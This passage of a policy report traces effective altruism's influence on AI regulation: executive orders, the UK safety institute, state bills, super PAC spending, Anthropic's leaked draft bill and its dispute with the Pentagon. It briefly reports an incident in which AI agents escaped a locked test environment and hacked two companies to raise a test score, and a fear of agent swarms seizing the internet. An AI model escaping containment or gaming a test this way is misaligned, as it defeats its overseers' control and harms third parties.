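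This is the strongest case of EA-linked influence on a federal text, because people from RAND took part and the result resembled their advice. But it doesn't show that the order would have been different without them. Seven companies had promised the White House in July to test their models before release and share information about risks, so officials were already pursuing such measures. Much of the order dealt with discrimination, workers and privacy, which were the concerns of AI ethics researchers.

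RAND's people also didn't get everything they wanted from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later explained that it was unfinished. The order required reports from developers but no licences. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

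### Britain's turn to AI safety

In March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law. Two months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". In June he put Ian Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models. Hogarth, a technology investor who owned shares in Anthropic, had recently called for developers to slow down.

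Several of the taskforce's advisers and partners had links to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy, sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and its early partners included the Center for AI Safety and the group that became METR. In an investigation, Politico went further and said that researchers affiliated with the movement "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. That description fits some of the advisers better than Hogarth or Sunak, who made the decisions.

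The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It is documented that people with EA links helped build the institute, but it is less clear why Sunak changed course. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, the scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about it, and Sunak wanted a field in which Britain could lead. He also heard the same warnings directly from AI companies. Neither the institute nor the declaration gave the government power to stop a model.

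### Three state bills

Influence is easier to trace in state legislatures because they keep drafts, amendments and lists of supporters. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its official sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps write a bill and campaigns for it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the attorney general could have sued them before any disaster.

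Anthropic asked California legislators to focus SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on punishing companies that caused catastrophes rather than on enforcement beforehand. In August 2024, legislators narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred and dropped a planned state agency. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes addressed Anthropic's core concerns, and Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A company with many effective altruists on its staff had therefore weakened the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

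According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, later state bills moved from liability to transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A group of experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended this approach. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, became an Anthropic trustee in early 2026, after SB 53 became law.

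The advocacy group Encode sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed. The law therefore placed little burden on Anthropic, and its support is weak evidence that it was willing to make sacrifices. SB 53 did not include the shutdown requirement. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the two AI bills that Newsom signed in 2026 did not include it either.

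In New York, state assemblyman Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act. Safety advocates commented on his drafts, and he spoke at a FAR AI event. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban on release and greatly reduced the fines. The final law resembles California's but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

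Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that, while Hochul was deciding, an industry-funded super PAC spent $118,350 on advertising against Bores, who was by then running for Congress, and that news of Hochul's possible changes came shortly afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the spending influenced her. Hochul had her own reasons to avoid a law much stricter than California's, and many companies were lobbying her directly.

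Amodei has since written that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. However, in 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised the definitions in New York's RAISE Act as too broad and unclear. The Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

In all three states, people close to the safety movement helped put a bill before legislators. But governors decided what became law, and each signed a weaker bill than advocates had first proposed.

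### Overriding the states

Many technology investors want Congress to preempt, or override, state AI rules with one light federal standard. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban to fit Senate rules, so that states would lose federal broadband money if they didn't comply. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

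Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order telling the Justice Department and other agencies to challenge "onerous" ones and to consider withholding money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition to the order from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that an executive order can't block states. California's AI law took effect in January 2026 despite the order.

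The order directed David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, to help prepare a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI laws, and the White House published a framework in March 2026. The New York Times had reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept hundreds of technology investments, many in companies connected to AI. Government ethics officials had approved his arrangements, and he denied any conflict. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

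Krishnan's former job is no better evidence of his influence than a Horizon fellowship is of a fellow's. Sacks's role is stronger evidence because a presidential order named his office as an author of the policy, while a fellow in a senator's office may or may not have worked on a bill. Sacks's investments don't show why he supported the policy, since he had opposed heavy regulation for years and many people with no investments in AI agree with him. But the documented connection between an investor and a federal text is more direct in his case than in any of the cases that involve effective altruists.

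### Two armies of donors

The investors also set out to change who sits in Congress through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network has one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit called Build American AI that campaigns on issues. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Schumer who is also a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

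In June 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* traced $25 million of the network's money to Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, and $100 million to Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although the company's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it. Build American AI has urged Congress to adopt the White House's framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

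The other network grew up around Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it, and it has three linked super PACs. Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that the group had raised that amount by the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of it in February. Three weeks later Anthropic gave another $20 million.

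Anthropic says both gifts are for education and policy work and can't be used to influence elections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). The restriction has only a limited effect, because a group with $20 million for education from one donor can spend its other donors' money on candidates. Many of those other donors are anonymous, so it's impossible to say how much of Public First's money comes from effective altruists.

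Some money went to elections without that restriction. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, whose filings are reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Several employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Transformer reported that by early 2026 Anthropic staff had also given $401,250 directly to the campaigns of Bores, Wiener, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

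In September, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, also said he would give no more.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light federal rules that replace state laws | Stricter rules and outside checks on developers |
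| Known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, the Brockmans and other investors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic staff and anonymous donors |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate looks better, at about 85% against 59%, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing a WIRED report, says most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. Both networks spent most heavily in primaries, where a little-known candidate has more to gain from advertising. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone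 to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

The biggest fight was the June primary for a Manhattan House seat, in which Bores was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026), of which Public First supplied $15 million by Bloomberg's count. He lost to Micah Lasher, who told both sides that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the other side spent more than twice as much, so the race is poor evidence that money decides such contests.

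Public First had a clearer success with Wiener and Rutinel, who will enter Congress in January 2027. Both had written state AI laws before the network backed them, so its donations may have helped elect them but didn't create their views. Leading the Future, by contrast, spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulations of the kind its donors oppose.

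Public opinion probably mattered more than either network. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than help it. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, mainly to elect Republicans. That was about four times as much as the two AI networks spent together, but Republicans lost both houses of Congress.

### Is safety talk a way to shut out rivals?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A rule can do this without being a fraud, and people who sincerely want the rule can end up on the same side as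 a company that profits from it.

The charge predates Sacks's version and has also come from the left. In 2023 Raji said that a licensing regime would entrench the existing giants because only some companies could cope with it. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden the companies with vast resources and leave small ones free.

Whether Levine is right depends on the revenue at which a rule starts to apply. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company that takes in $10 billion and 25% from a start-up that takes in $20 million. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, for which that cost would be less than 1%. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 would have exempted developers with revenue below $50 million. The laws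 Anthropic has helped pass therefore do little to keep small companies out.

These laws could still affect competition among large AI companies. A company that has already written safety plans pays less to comply than a rival that hasn't, which gives Anthropic, for example, an advantage over xAI. But the advantage is small, and the rival can remove it by writing its own plans.

Rules about control over released models are a more serious example. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut their systems down. Anthropic could comply easily, but a company that publishes its weights could not. A strict version of the rule would hurt Anthropic's open-weight competitors most, even if its sponsors cared only about safety. Any such bill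 should specify the requirements for published weights.

The donations fit poorly with Sacks's theory. If safety rules protected the leading companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to give $25 million to a network that opposes those rules. The network's investors might oppose the rules because they own many start-ups, though most of these are too small for the existing laws to cover. Clark, Anthropic's policy head, also tweeted in 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while Altman was asking the Senate for it.

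In September 2026, Trump made a different accusation, asking whether the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. This conflicts with Sacks's charge, since rules that would ruin Anthropic can't also help it beat its rivals.

None of this shows that Anthropic's motives are pure. It has spent $40 million to promote regulation, its reputation for caution helps it sell to businesses, and the rules it has supported so far have cost it little. Outsiders could learn more about its motives from what it asked for in private.

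### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, officials could block a model only when a catastrophe was both foreseeable and imminent, meaning more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or damage above $1 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could halt a model by itself.

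*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the independent evaluators who assess AI companies. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the AI companies would choose and pay them. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order would harm the developer and its users, but the draft didn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and give the Commerce Department no way to write stronger standards later.

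The draft fell short of the company's public position. When Amodei called for binding rules in June, he wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private evaluators. He also asked for protection against political favouritism, which the draft's role for a judge does provide.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Anthropic's leaked draft bill made him "viscerally angry". According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought it a fairly reasonable safety bill. He said it offered more than other leading companies had, though it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He also thought there was a respectable reason to limit emergency powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had cause to worry about this, since earlier in the year the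 government had briefly shut down two of its models over security concerns and the military had labelled the company a security risk.

thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs. Cimino said the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language and left out some ideas that were too new. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to leave states a clearer role, and that some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill that didn't override any state laws.

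The draft is evidence against Sacks's version of the capture charge. A company that wanted to shut out its rivals would have asked for licences, expensive tests and a regulator with wide powers, but this bill would have been cheap for everybody. The draft fits a different kind of capture much better, in which a company helps to write mild rules that prevent stricter ones. That kind doesn't require fear-mongering, and it is what critics usually accuse Leading the Future of wanting.

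It also counts against the idea that effective altruists dictate Anthropic's lobbying. Much of the anger came from safety advocates with ties to the movement, and Hashim's publication gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. These critics could embarrass the company into promising changes, but they didn't write the bill and most had not seen it.

Six weeks later Amodei published a much stronger outline. It included evaluators with employee-level access and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He may have changed his mind because of the backlash, or because Democrats had won Congress in the meantime. Critics still said the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances.

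### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government can stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
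| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce asks a federal judge | Overrides many of them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Commerce blocks it, but sets no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger ones in place |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before release | Leaves stronger ones in place |
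| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce blocks a model that fails its standards | Leaves stronger ones in place |

The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws changed most. The July version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's new version doesn't, and Obernolte, the bill's original Republican co-author, has not signed on to it. The election is a simpler explanation for this shift than any donor's influence. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and most of them didn't want to weaken their own states' laws.

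The accusation of regulatory capture fits some of the three bills better than others. MONITOR comes closest to the licensing that Raji criticised in 2023, and its effect on competition will depend on which models count as advanced. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. If the limit applied only above a set level of capability, it would hold back the leading companies while their rivals caught up. If it applied to everyone at the same rate, it could keep companies in their present order, with Anthropic near the top. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, a risk that grows with the number of customers.

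Public First supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, in 2026. This links a safety donor to a strong safety bill, but it doesn't show that the money changed her position. Maloy had already introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, and Public First says it aims to back candidates who agree with it. To show that the money influenced her, a critic would need to find an earlier bill or vote on which she took the opposite side.

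The opponents can spend their money on an easier task, because stopping a bill takes far fewer votes than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto with all 100 senators voting, it would need 11. Trump prefers the voluntary accord that he and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, which relies largely on internal and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028.

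## Why did the Trump administration attack effective altruism?

The administration's dispute with effective altruism began over a military contract. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was the first of their models to get clearance for classified work. By February 2026 the other three companies had agreed to let the armed forces use their models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had not, according to KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026).

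### Two uses Anthropic refused

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Dario Amodei on 24 February and threatened to blacklist Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Officials said he might also invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law for emergencies, to make the company supply its models without restrictions. Two days later, Amodei refused to allow Anthropic's models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

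Amodei's objections were narrow. He supported using AI for foreign intelligence and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to defence, but he said current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life, and he thought this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up with AI. He also noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

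On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they were cutting Anthropic off. Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and called its terms of service "defective altruism", according to the text reprinted on the effective altruism movement's forum as *Department of War*. Forlini quotes the first phrase alongside posts from September but doesn't date it. This makes the administration's hostility look newer than it is.

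Hegseth's label fitted the backgrounds of some of the people refusing better than it fitted their reasons, since neither of Amodei's objections relies on effective altruism. He did not mention extinction or future generations. A civil libertarian could share his view of surveillance, and a cautious general could share his view of the weapons. Former military personnel supported Anthropic, as did employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

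Government lawyers later told the courts that the blacklisting was a response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its views on AI safety. But in March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because it had a "different policy preference" built into it. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he blamed the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. A buyer can reasonably object to a product that refuses lawful work, but Michael also objected to the beliefs behind the refusal.

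### Two courts

Hegseth signed the formal order on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. He had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one designation on 26 March, while an appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the other, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

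The final rulings also differed. On 27 August the California judge found "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment" (quoted in Gellis and Masnick, 2026) and permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures. The law in that case covers sabotage by an adversary, and the judge held that a company openly enforcing its contract did not fit that description. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive.

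The majority in Washington said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and did not disagree with the California ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Trump nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush nominated the dissenter. The Pentagon may now remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Katsas's reasoning treats the values Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the product, much as Miller would but Pitt would not.

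Some conservatives also objected to the government's conduct. After the California ruling, *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, criticised officials for making flimsy national security claims and attacking a business on social media.

### The summer of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a test of cybersecurity skills. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that OpenAI had paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

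A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

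Reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 on the first day, Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave 1,324. The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

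Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and the post had more than 150 million views within three days. Michael replied at a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the dangers, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026).

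On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the agents in OpenAI's incident had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

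Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models too weak to show it. Current models do show it, so he thought that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
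- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that companies still had to work out the details, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. They endorsed pacing rather than the whole plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk named no specific policy, and that Anthropic and xAI were still raising or seeking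 huge sums to build more capable models.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration responded on Monday 14 September. The X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports these remarks and says David Sacks calls groups linked to effective altruism the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

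Two days later, the same Pentagon account posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). Gold reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy (2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*).

The following week a memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote it, so the news agency AFP's later description of it as "a White House memo" is misleading. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo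 also covers abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying Amodei directly to any of them.

The memo listed Amodei among the people who "built" the movement's network and described his sister's marriage to Holden Karnofsky as part of "the Anthropic knot". The marriage and Amodei's early pledge to give to charity are both real. But other people created the pledge, and the memo gave no example of a decision that the marriage changed.

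### The White House accord

On 29 September, at the White House, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditors' findings. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (The Standard, 2026) reports that they also said they would try to stop their systems from hacking into others. None of these promises limits the pace of development.

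Trump called the accord "morally binding". No court can enforce it, though under the text, its steps could still be turned into law. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than companies grading only their own (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Earlier that day Trump had said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, the Associated Press reported. Amodei signed, but said afterwards that the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

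Trump's allies were attacking Amodei as the face of "doomerism" five days before he signed an agreement with the president. The simplest explanation is that the administration mainly wanted to prevent binding limits on AI and used effective altruism as a convenient label for the people who wanted them. Trump says openly that he wants AI to advance quickly to stay ahead of China and help the economy grow. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation use culture-war attacks on the movement to discredit a much broader public fear of AI before it leads to legislation. Sources told Curi and Caputo that, six weeks before the midterm elections, Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety.

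Other motives probably contributed. Michael had helped to lead the failed negotiations with Anthropic before he criticised its beliefs on television, so at least one person carried the February quarrel into September. Political donations are a weaker explanation. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and other AI executives and investors were also among its largest donors. But Brockman's company had called for pacing by then, and Trump had favoured fast development for years. Any influence the donations had on the campaign is undocumented.

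### The case against an unelected few

*The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) made the fullest argument for the administration's side. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, objects that effective altruists see no reason to favour one country, or even one species, over another. He describes their organisations as "overlapping institutions and fortunes" that agree only that ordinary people should not control the future. He also calls them a Leninist vanguard, which claims to know the future better than everyone else and therefore to have the right to make them comply.

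The argument is stronger without the reference to Lenin. Nobody can check a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because there are no past cases to count. The people who make such forecasts ask for limits on AI that would have downsides for everyone, including patients waiting for treatments that AI might find. They are unelected, and a small number of donors pay many of them. Some of their friends run a company that would have to obey the limits, and others work for the groups that would check whether it did. They may all be sincere and intelligent, but in a democracy that doesn't entitle them to decide for everyone else.

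Michael argues that when a company trains its own policy into a model and sells it to the army, the company still decides what soldiers can do with it, even where Congress has set no limit. Amodei's remark that the law hadn't caught up with surveillance supports this argument, because changing the law is legislators' job. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, a partisan essay, adds that Anthropic loosened its own safety policy under commercial pressure just before it told the Pentagon that its principles were fixed. That is a fair complaint, though loosening the policy made it easier for Anthropic to compete, while refusing the Pentagon put its government business at risk.

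The comparison with a vanguard fails because Lenin's party seized the state, whereas the employees petitioned the American government and two of Amodei's three steps depend on governments. Trump was free to refuse, and he did. The criticism fits Amodei's first step better, since companies can choose their own evaluators without anyone voting on it. It also fits the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to supervise themselves.

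Sankar's point about special knowledge also applies to both sides. If nobody can know the chance of a catastrophe, nobody can know that it is close to zero, and "the whole thing is a hoax" is a more confident forecast than most effective altruists would make. Someone has to choose a policy without knowing, and Sankar's argument is a good reason for elected officials to make that choice, but not a reason for them to choose speed.

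Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose other suppliers, and three had already agreed to its terms, so Anthropic had no veto over military policy. Michael's argument would be much stronger if every capable developer had refused, because a few companies would then have overruled the government in practice. The blacklisting also went beyond choosing another supplier, since it barred other contractors from using Claude in defence work.

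### Replies from the movement and from its critics

Peter Singer replied on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He described effective altruism as tens of thousands of people who have sent $1.4 billion to charities that GiveWell and similar evaluators recommend. He contrasted Trump's low approval ratings with an Economist finding that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it.

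Singer's reply is a stronger response to the memo than to Sankar. Effective altruists pay for malaria medicine, so they are not putting shrimp before families, but saving children's lives doesn't qualify them to decide how fast AI should develop. The Economist finding covers only people who already knew about the ideas, and they may be more sympathetic than the average voter.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it could explain itself better. He saw the attention as an opportunity and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference in October, according to Khaleej Times. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, though he admits that this sometimes leaves its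 story untold. The lack of a leader makes it hard to picture the movement as a disciplined vanguard, but a few large donors can still have a lot of power.

Some people who fear AI do not want to defend effective altruism. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls the popular versions of these ideas absurd and finds it troubling that so many people who warn about AI hold them, but adds that this doesn't show AI is safe. Duncan, a software engineer, criticises the rationalist community for abuse, race science and sympathy for autocracy, and argues that this history matters now that its alumni are asking for the public's trust.

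In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Williams likewise doesn't want effective altruists to lead the opposition to AI. These objections are a problem for the administration's strategy, because someone who accepts everything in the memo about shrimp and digital minds can still want strict limits on AI, and may want them more because effective altruists helped to build the companies.

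### Did effective altruists coordinate the slowdown?

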